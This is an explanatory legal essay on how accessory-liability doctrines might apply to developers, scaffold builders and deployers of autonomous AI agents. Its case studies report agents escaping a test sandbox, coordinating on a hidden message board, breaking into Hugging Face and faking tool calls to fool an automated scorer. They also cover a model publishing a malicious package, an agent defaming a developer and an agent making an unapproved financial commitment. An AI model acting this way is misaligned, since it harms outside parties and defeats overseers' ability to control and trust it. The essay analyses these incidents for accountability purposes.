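# Accessory liability for harm done by autonomous AI agents: incitement, agreement and assistance applied to developers, scaffold builders and deployers

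## What accessory liability is, and whom it might reach

Accessory liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. A person becomes liable by encouraging the wrong, agreeing to it or helping with it. Lawyers call whoever commits the wrong the principal and the others accessories. In the gun-industry case *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (FindLaw, 2025), the U.S. Supreme Court described "a centuries-old view of culpability" under which someone who deliberately helps another person complete a crime may be responsible for it too.

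Courts developed the rules on accessory liability for dealings between people, not for AI agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the term "AI agent" broadly for AI systems that operate with little or no human oversight, and stresses that neither the developer nor the deployer fully determines in advance how such a system will behave. An agent can break into a computer system, defame someone or fix prices when no person is directing it. Several companies will usually have contributed to making that possible. The rules that determine whether any of them is an accessory are much easier to see in a case involving only people.

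### A burglary and its accessories

A burglar forces the back door of a jeweller's shop and leaves with a tray of watches. A friend spent weeks urging him to do it. A partner planned the job with him for half the proceeds but stayed at home during the burglary. A supplier sold him the crowbar. Only the burglar entered the shop, so he is the principal. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, defines a principal as someone who performs or causes the prohibited act with the state of mind that the offence requires. If the partner had also gone in and filled a bag, both men would be principals, and a court could convict either of them without relying on the law of accessories.

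The friend is liable for encouraging the burglar, an offense called solicitation in American law and incitement in older English law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hansen* (2023) describes it as the intentional encouragement of an unlawful act, and the crime is complete as soon as the encouragement occurs. The friend could therefore be guilty even if the burglar had gone home without attempting the burglary.

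The partner is liable for conspiracy, which is essentially an agreement to commit a crime. According to the U.S. Congressional Research Service's overview *Federal Conspiracy Law*, the crime is complete once two or more people agree, though some statutes also require one of them to take a concrete step, such as renting a van. Again, the burglary need not happen. If it does, a court can convict the partner of both the conspiracy and the burglary, as well as other foreseeable crimes the burglar commits to further the plan.

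The supplier is liable for helping, which lawyers call aiding and abetting. His liability is derivative, meaning it exists only if someone else has committed a wrong. If nobody uses the crowbar, he has not aided a burglary. Prosecutors must prove that somebody committed the offence, but they need not convict the burglar or even name him. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) cites *Standefer*, a Supreme Court case in which the aider's conviction stood although a jury had acquitted the person he aided of the same charge.

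Once the burglary has happened, the friend who urged it can also be an accessory to it, on top of any separate offence of solicitation. The federal statute on accomplices, 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime, and makes that person punishable as a principal. At common law most felonies carried the death penalty, and judges put procedural obstacles in the way of convicting accessories, apparently to spare them. Congress abolished the general distinction between principals and accessories in 1909. English law also allows a court to punish an accessory as if he were the principal.

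### The ladder of mental states

Each rule also requires prosecutors or plaintiffs to prove a particular state of mind, called the mental element or mens rea, so none of these people is guilty merely because of what he did. Federal law has no uniform set of definitions for these mental states, so the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) borrows the terms of the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute. The plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* ranks the Code's four mental states from most to least culpable. A person selling a crowbar could have any of the four.

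| State of mind | Meaning | The supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result and acting to bring it about | Hates the jeweller and sells the crowbar so that the burglary will happen |
| Knowledge | Being aware that the result is practically certain | Has heard the whole plan, does not care how it turns out, and wants the price of a crowbar |
| Recklessness | Consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk | Hears the buyer ask how to open a shop door quietly at night, sees the likely reason, and sells anyway |
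| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Hears the same question and thinks nothing of it |

A person is wilfully blind if he believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it, as when a supplier strongly suspects the truth and cuts the buyer off before he can explain. Courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under strict liability, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. Legislatures reserve strict liability mostly for dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances.

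The biggest gap between levels of fault is between knowledge and recklessness. In *Borden*, as summarised by the American Law Institute (2021), Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that reckless and negligent people care too little about a risk of injury, whereas people who act with purpose or knowledge deliberately choose to act, fully aware of the harm. Criminal accessory rules mostly require at least knowledge. Just Security's practitioner guide *Artificial Guilt?* sets a higher threshold for aiding and abetting. It requires an affirmative act done with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and treats knowledge alone as insufficient.

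Much depends on what exactly the supplier knows. The Supreme Court explained, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), that an ordinary merchant does not become liable for every criminal misuse of his goods, even if he knows that some customers will misuse them. His position differs from that of someone who has heard that a particular buyer will break into a particular shop on Friday night and joins in anyway. In *Rosemond* (2014), quoted in the Congressional Research Service's report on accomplices, the Court held that a person who actively participates in a scheme "knowing its extent and character" intends the scheme's commission. A company that sells access to an AI model to millions of customers will usually look more like the merchant, unless it has been warned about a particular agent or task.

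The accessory's state of mind must also match the offence they are charged with. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of someone who encourages another person to take a bicycle without permission and return it later. If the taker keeps the bicycle, he is guilty of theft. The person who encouraged him is guilty only of unauthorised taking, because the encouragement did not extend to depriving the owner permanently. The same mismatch is likely whenever a company gives an agent a task and the agent commits a wrong while doing it.

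### Who stands around an AI agent

On its own, a language model produces text. To turn it into an agent, somebody writes a program, called a scaffold, that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, runs any command in the model's reply, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. The scaffold repeats this until the task ends or a limit stops it. This arrangement creates three roles: developer, scaffold builder and deployer.

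The model developer trains the model and sets its built-in safeguards. Because it chooses the training data and the behaviour that training rewards, it has the most influence over which requests the model refuses. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gives up much of that control.

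The scaffold builder writes the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions and runs it in a loop. The builder decides whether the agent can reach the open internet, whether it must ask a human before running a command, how long it may keep trying after a failure, and what it records in its logs. Of the three roles, this one has the least obvious counterpart in the burglary, because someone who sells a burglar a crowbar doesn't also set limits on how the burglar uses it.

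The deployer sets the agent running for a purpose, picks its task, gives it passwords and data, connects it to a network, and decides who, if anyone, monitors the agent.

The developer, scaffold builder and deployer may be three separate companies, as when an accounting firm buys an agent from a software vendor that rents its model from an AI laboratory. A hobbyist who downloads a published model and writes a loop for it is both scaffold builder and deployer. A laboratory that tests its own model in its own software holds all three roles. The facts are then easier to gather, because they are in one company's files, but there is no second company with which the laboratory could have made an agreement.

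*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes the general difficulty as the "problem of many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to an AI system that it is hard to pick out one who is responsible. Coco also distinguishes violations committed with AI from violations committed by AI. If a deployer orders an agent to empty a bank account, the agent is a tool and the deployer is an ordinary suspect. Cases in which nobody gave such an order are harder.

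A company has no mind of its own, so courts look for purpose or knowledge in the people who act for it. As the Congressional Research Service explains in its conspiracy overview, a corporation is criminally liable for crimes that its officers, employees and agents commit at least partly for its benefit. "Agents" here means people with authority to act for another, not AI agents. In practice, whether a developer "knew" something usually depends on what particular employees had seen, and when.

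### Criminal and civil proceedings

The burglary can lead to two separate cases. In the criminal case, a prosecutor acts for the state, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment by prison or a fine. In the civil case, the jeweller sues, needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and seeks compensation or a court order to stop some conduct. If the evidence leaves a jury about 70 per cent sure that the supplier knew the plan, that is enough to prove the supplier's knowledge in the civil case but not in the criminal one.

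A company convicted of a crime faces mostly financial penalties, though a court can imprison its employees. Conspiracy under the general federal statute carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual, and a fine of up to $500,000 for an organisation. That is low for a large AI company, but the fine can be higher if the gain or loss from the offence is large enough. In a Congressional Research Service example that assumes this, the federal sentencing guidelines recommend a fine of $6.3 million. A court may also order a convicted defendant to repay victims.

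A criminal rule does not by itself let a victim sue for damages. According to the Congressional Research Service, no general federal statute covers civil aiding and abetting, so a plaintiff must rely on a specific federal statute that allows such a claim or on state tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Courts do occasionally apply criminal aiding rules in civil cases, as in *Smith & Wesson*. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, which a federal statute protected unless they had knowingly broken a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Mexico alleged that they had done so by aiding illegal sales, so the Supreme Court applied the criminal rules, and Mexico lost. In a concurrence, Justice Clarence Thomas worried that such suits force companies to contest their criminal guilt without the protections that criminal defendants receive.

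### The missing principal

Accessory rules require a guilty principal, and an AI agent is not a legal person, meaning a human being or organisation that can owe duties and answer in court. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer system and causes damage without anyone having told it to go there, there may be no offender. Coco reports that most scholars of international law reject criminal responsibility for AI, because a machine lacks the awareness that a mental element requires and punishment would be meaningless to it. Some writers use the term "hard AI crimes" for cases where no one can trace the crime to a person's wrongful act. A company that helped such an agent may therefore have assisted an act that is nobody's crime. Liability for encouragement or agreement faces a similar problem, since conspiracy takes two persons and solicitation requires a person to solicit. Just Security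 describes the result as a potential accountability gap, with real victims and no obvious person to punish.

An analyst therefore starts by setting out what each company built, permitted and knew. An incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, provides a real example. The analyst then looks for a wrong to which a company could be an accessory, because derivative liability fails without one, however much help the company gave. This step includes considering innocent agency, the rule that someone who commits a crime through a person who cannot be guilty is the principal.

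The accessory doctrines are worth testing one by one only after that. Incitement and solicitation come first, since words of encouragement can be enough and no completed crime is necessary. Agreement is next. It also needs no completed crime, but it does need a second party. Criminal aiding and abetting follows, and requires both a completed offence and a demanding state of mind. Civil aiding and abetting is fourth and has an easier standard of proof. The last test is whether the company is at fault for what it did or failed to do itself, which requires no other wrongdoer. This may be the most promising civil route. Herbosch argues that, in tort law, AI agents largely resemble traditional products, and that existing rules need targeted refinements rather than replacement.

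## Establishing what each company did and knew

Incitement, agreement, assistance and own-fault liability all depend on the same facts, so an analyst collects those first. Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, expects accountability questions to focus on what companies knew while developing their models, how well they understood what could happen, and what guardrails they had (Jamaica Gleaner, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026).

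What a company does and knows changes during a project. It may train a model without suspecting a danger, learn of the danger a month later and run the model again anyway. Courts generally ask what a person knew when they acted, so what an engineer learned on 20 July cannot show that the company knew of the danger when it launched on 7 July. The analyst therefore examines each company at four moments: when it designed its part of the system, when the agent was launched, while the harm was happening, and after the first warning. For each moment, the analyst records what the company controlled, what its people knew and what it could still stop. The moments do not always come in that order. OpenAI staff, for example, had several warnings before the launch that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

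### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI trained the models, built the test environment and launched the runs, so it was the developer, scaffold builder and deployer.

OpenAI said in its technical report of August 2026 that it ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky commands that OpenAI uses in its products. Safety depended instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct internet connection. The sandbox was only partly sealed, because agents could install software from a shared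 internal store that could fetch files from outside.

On 8 July agents exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and some began using the store to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and one from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used this unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

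Many of these agents were given exercises that could not be solved as written. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to cheat, and Hugging Face was a means of passing the test. OpenAI describes them as hunting for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

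The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, obtain further credentials and some internal data, and download four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) gives Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. That period starts two days before OpenAI's date for the break-in, so a figure can depend on which company's logs it comes from.

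OpenAI did not know it was responsible when Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data were affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents interfering with its internal systems, and staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced the credentials. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July.

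### What OpenAI's staff had seen by 7 July

The title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair, but a lawyer also needs to know who at OpenAI saw the signs.

Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software store both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and on 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

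| Moment | What OpenAI controlled | What its people knew | What it could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, up to late May | Training, the sandbox and the shared store | The product safeguards were off, and models often cheat on tests | It could seal the store or change what training rewarded |
| After the first warning, 26 May to 6 July | Every test run and the network around it | One team had seen the board and forbidden internet access; responders saw a board in June and a takeover in July | Any run, including the one it let continue on 27 June |
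| Launch, 7 July | The model, the tasks, the safeguards and the decision to restart | Agents in this test had just taken over an internal system | The whole exercise, by not restarting it |
| During the harm, 8 to 13 July | The machines on which the agents ran | Apparently nothing about an attack on an outside company | Any run, if someone had been watching |

The restart deserves the closest attention. OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate that the message board existed or what the contact between agents meant. Yet its responders had identified a board on 27 June. An investigator would ask who approved the restart and whether that person had read the June findings. A person who had read them would have known that agents in this test had repeatedly broken out of their limits. If the person who approved the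 restart never received the findings, the case for negligence is strong, but the case for knowledge is much weaker.

Even the first version would not show that OpenAI knew agents would attack another company. An incident on 26 May comes closer, when agents doing unrelated research used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion. If the team that spotted the forbidden internet access had also seen what the agents were doing with it, OpenAI would have had six weeks' notice of the same kind of wrong against the same victim. California alleges more than 80 earlier losses of control, which would add to the warnings if the state proved them. The lawsuits are best considered under the test of the company's own fault.

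OpenAI discovered only after the incident, when it reviewed training records, that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the tools they expected were missing or broken, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. A company does not know what is in a record that nobody has read, and it is not wilfully blind unless someone suspected what the record contained and chose not to look. The record may still help to prove negligence if a reasonable developer would have checked it.

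OpenAI's tests also suggest that it could have stopped the agents in time. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In another experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI was testing these defences against an incident it already understood, so the results probably overstate how well they work. But the second experiment helps separate the scaffold builder's role from the developer's, because OpenAI changed the scaffold but not the model. It is evidence that the scaffold builder's decisions can matter a great deal even when the developer has trained a model badly.

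### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Meta and Google have made similar disclosures.

Anthropic trained the models and had them tested in an environment that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic says neither company knew this. It began its review and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, and identified the incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it could reach only two of the three, and neither of those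 two had noticed anything.

If that account is right, neither company knew of the danger at launch or during the harm, but both could have prevented it. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem. Its record therefore suggests carelessness more than knowing help. OpenAI's record differs because its staff restarted the tests after seeing agents escape.

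In the case least favorable to Anthropic's view of its models, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that such an act was "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

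In July Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it withdrew that reading and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after adding signs that the target was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have inferred what a model believed from what the model wrote. An analyst should likewise record what the company told the agent, which the prompt proves, separately from why the agent acted, which is an inference.

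The analysis can depend heavily on whether testers knew at launch that the model could reach real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another test, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so they knew from the start that it could reach real systems. Anthropic and Irregular say they did not know this in their own tests.

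### Cases with separate builders and deployers

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code contribution from an AI agent, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold for agents that keep working without supervision. Its anonymous operator later came forward. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" and had rotated the agent between models from different companies. He has apologised, and says he neither ordered the post nor read it before publication.

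The operator was the deployer. He chose the agent's instructions, gave it its own accounts and let it publish without review, so he knew at launch that nobody would check its posts before they went out. He could also switch it off. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active after Shambaugh's first complaint, when nobody had yet claimed responsibility. If the operator had seen the complaint by then, leaving the agent running is the most damaging fact against him, because he could no longer claim that its conduct surprised him.

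OpenClaw's developers had enabled an agent to act across many services, but they probably could not stop a copy running on somebody else's virtual machine. A company serving one of the models online could have cut off the operator if it had learned which customer he was. The analyst must also find out which model was running when the agent wrote the post, because a company whose model was used only to fix bugs the week before did not help with the attack.

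The second case is commercial. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) relies on a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

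Heyneman was both the deployer and the person who lost money. The important facts are whether the product had a spending cap, whether it asked for approval before making a commitment, and whether he had given it general authority to sign contracts. The vendor knows the first two from the product's design, without having seen the negotiation.

### Direction at launch and at the moment of harm

Heyneman was asleep when the agent made the deal, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. No human was directing either agent at the moment of harm, but people had directed both at launch by choosing their goals, tools and permissions and how long they could continue. A company that argues that nobody was directing its agent during the harm still has to account for those choices.

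Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from an agent's logs. Yao would ask them about the harmful step itself, because an agent can start within its authority and later exceed it. The questions also fit the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Question | Hugging Face | Software maintainer | Davos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes: solve the exercise | Yes: find bugs, contribute code and blog about it | Yes: arrange a speaking slot or meetings |
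| Do the agent's steps connect that goal to the harm? | Mostly, through efforts to cheat the scorer | Weakly: the attack did not improve any code | Yes: sponsorship was a way in |
| Did the agent have permission for the step? | No | To publish, yes; to attack someone, not specifically | Depends on the payment authority he gave it |
| Did it take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

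Yao distinguishes an agent that uses unauthorised means towards its assigned goal from one that has replaced that goal. He compares the first to a contractor choosing his own methods and the second to an employee who abandons his work to pursue private business. The Hugging Face agents are harder to place than the Davos agent. They were told to use only the intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Still, most of what they did was an attempt to get a passing score, which is a bad way of pursuing their assigned goal.

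METR found that agents sometimes went further, running experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help others on the board. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. When an agent carries out such an assignment to the detriment of its own exercise, its conduct is only loosely connected to what OpenAI had asked it to do, and much of the immediate direction comes from another agent. Whether agents can conspire is a question for the test of agreement.

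Yao's questions work well for finding where an agent departed from its instructions, but the answers don't establish what any company knew at that point. Two developers could have identical agent logs even if one had ignored three warnings and the other had received none.

### What logs can prove

An agent's log normally contains its instructions, the commands it ran, the results it received and any written reasoning. Investigators can use the log, together with permission settings and approvals, to establish who authorised what and in which order. METR worked from about 1,300 such transcripts and a copy of the message board. It estimates that the transcripts cover well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board by message source, but says many lack small pieces because the agents' computing environments had reset. The transcripts did not record when individual actions occurred,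 so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found faked tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents had developed this trick to deceive the automated scorer. METR saw only small, obvious trials of it, but cannot rule out better fakes. There was so much text that METR delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and it found errors in their work.

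A company's records can be checked against those on another company's machines. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion partly because credentials in its files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the same outside storage account appeared in both investigations. A court could rely on such a match more confidently than on a single transcript.

Agent logs contain little evidence of what employees knew. That evidence is in alerts, incident tickets, messages between on-call staff and the approval to restart. METR's agreed scope excluded the events in May and OpenAI's handling of the incident, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. The public account of who at OpenAI saw which warning therefore comes from OpenAI itself. Its admission about 27 June is fairly credible because it is so unhelpful to the company. But its statement that senior staff missed the message board helps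 the company, so a plaintiff would want the underlying messages. Some of the investigation may be hard to obtain because experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, and OpenAI could claim legal privilege over that work.

Where logs are missing, Yao would let a court draw an inference against whoever controlled the logging, or make that party disprove the claim. This would discourage companies from keeping poor records, but it suits civil cases better than criminal ones, which have a higher standard of proof. Either measure must apply only to the party that actually controlled the logs. In the Shambaugh case, the operator ran the agent on his own virtual machine, so a gap in the agent's local logs would be a reason to doubt him, not OpenClaw's developers.

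## Finding a wrong to which a company could be an accessory

After establishing the facts, the analyst asks who committed the wrong. In the burglary, it was clearly the burglar. In the Hugging Face intrusion, no human is known to have sent the agents, and the agents are not legal persons, so there may be no wrong to which OpenAI could be an accessory, however careless its staff were.

This step therefore decides most cases in which an agent acted without direction. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, warned in its 2025 discussion paper on AI that autonomous systems might cause harm for which no person is liable. The paper proposed no reforms.

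### The German rule

The requirement is strict in German law. Section 26 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally induces another person to commit an intentional unlawful act, and section 27 punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit one. An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot be the principal under either section, whether or not it has intentions.

The principal need not be blameworthy. Under section 29, courts judge each participant's guilt separately, so someone who helped an insane burglar can still be guilty, provided the burglar acted intentionally. If the principal made an innocent mistake, however, nobody can be an accessory. Suppose a fraudster tells a removal man that the jeweller has ordered a move, and the removal man empties the shop. The removal man does not intend to steal, so nobody can instigate or aid a theft by him. German courts would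 instead treat the fraudster as the principal under section 25, which covers a person who commits an offence through another.

American prosecutors face a similar difficulty with an AI agent, because Congress wrote federal offences for persons.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that point to an AI agent in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent that shops for its user. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the agent sends screenshots of the browser from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, and Perplexity chose not to label the agent's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a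 similar California statute, and in March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues.

On 4 August three appeal judges lifted the injunction. Amazon had relied on a part of the CFAA that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges took that word to mean a person. They treated the agent as a tool and asked whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. On the evidence before them, they concluded that the user had entered the computers with the agent's help. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

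The court held only that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, which was a forecast made for a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment. It did not decide whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry, whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or whether Amazon could prove the other parts of its CFAA claim, including loss. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

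In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The 2026 panel distinguished that case partly because the earlier judges had assumed there was "access" without discussing the question. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the new ruling but notes that it leaves the 2016 precedent in place. In comments added to the post, the law professor Eric Goldman says that a software provider will at some point do enough to become the legally relevant actor, but that nobody can yet see where that point lies.

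The court worried that if Perplexity were the one accessing Amazon, its users might face criminal charges for conspiring with it or aiding it. Who could be an accessory therefore depends on who is treated as the principal. On the court's own reading, the user accesses Amazon, so a user whose access was a crime would be the principal and Perplexity might have aided that user. The judges did not need to consider that possibility.

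The ruling is of limited help to OpenAI. Perplexity could point to a user who had chosen Amazon and whose computer contacted Amazon's servers, but OpenAI had no separate user, and its agents ran on machines it controlled. If anyone used a tool to enter Hugging Face's computers, OpenAI is the obvious candidate.

Its better defence rests on the word "intentionally", which the judges did not have to apply to an agent that chose its own target. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents probably did not violate the CFAA, partly because no human decided to break in. *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 decision about an early internet worm, complicates that defence, as the discussion of the company's own fault explains.

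### Looking for a human wrongdoer

The simplest way round the gap is to find a human who committed the wrong, which is sometimes easy. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases. Claude did most of the work, but the hackers wanted the break-ins and are the principals.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) opens with three harder scenarios, in which agents hire people through online labour platforms such as Fiverr.

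- **A misaligned agent.** A user asks an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to form a company and hold its meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime.
- **An unknown user.** The user hides behind a proxy or a shell company, so investigators cannot tell whether he ordered the crime or the agent exceeded his instructions.
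- **A team of agents.** A user tells several agents to commit a crime. They recruit further agents and people, each of whom may see only a fragment of the plan.

Krook gives the example of a terrorist plot split into such fragments. One person buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack and a third rents storage space, while others find the site of a sporting event and buy tickets. Each errand is lawful, and nobody running just one would know about the plot.

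A person hired by an AI agent can be the principal offender, depending on what he knows. A worker who realises that he is collecting money for a pyramid scheme commits the offence himself, even though software hired him, and a company that knowingly helped him could be an accessory. If he does not realise this, he is innocent, and the principal would have to be whoever sent him. If an AI agent sent him on its own initiative, there is no principal. A company is therefore less likely to be liable as an accessory when the agent conceals its plan from its workers than when it explains the plan to them.

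Krook is too pessimistic about cases where the user is unknown. Prosecutors do not have to name the principal. If the surviving instructions prove that somebody ordered the crime, a company that knowingly helped could be an accessory to that unidentified person. If the instructions are lost, prosecutors may be unable to show that any human intended the crime.

The paper then works through five scenarios, each with four possible defendants. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook counts one of clear liability (a user who deliberately orders a crime), ten that depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine with no liability. But five of those nine are for the AI agent itself, which Krook counts as a defendant in every scenario, so the tally makes the gap look larger than it is.

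In another respect, Krook makes the gap in liability look too small. He relies on an English rule under which someone who joined in one crime was also guilty of a further crime that he foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016) and now treats foresight only as evidence of intention. A user who merely foresees that an agent might go further is therefore less likely to be liable than Krook suggests.

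A search for a human may also stop at the wrong one. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and later charged the safety driver. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses the incident to argue that blame may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. This is a good reason to keep investigating after finding a culprit, but the search is still useful. Even the nearest human is guilty only if he had the required state of mind, and if he did, his guilt allows a court to ask whether a company helped him.

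### Innocent agency

The removal man who empties the shop by mistake is an innocent agent, and the fraudster who deceived him commits the theft. Krook illustrates the rule with an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

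Federal law has a statutory version in 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), under which anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would have been an offence had he or another person done it directly. Model Penal Code § 2.06(2)(a) similarly makes a person answerable for conduct he causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in, if he himself acts with the state of mind the offence requires.

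The Code's wording raises a technical problem because it refers to an innocent person, and an AI agent is not a person. Section 2(b) avoids this problem by referring to an act without specifying who or what performs it. A court could also class the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did, and treat the human as acting directly. For example, someone who programs a drone to drop a brick through the jeweller's window has broken the window, so the court doesn't need the doctrine of innocent agency.

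The human's state of mind is a much harder obstacle, because innocent agency attributes the agent's act to him, but not an intention he never had. The user who asked for lots of money wilfully caused an agent to do business, but not to commit fraud. Saunders, by contrast, intended to kill someone, though not the person who died.

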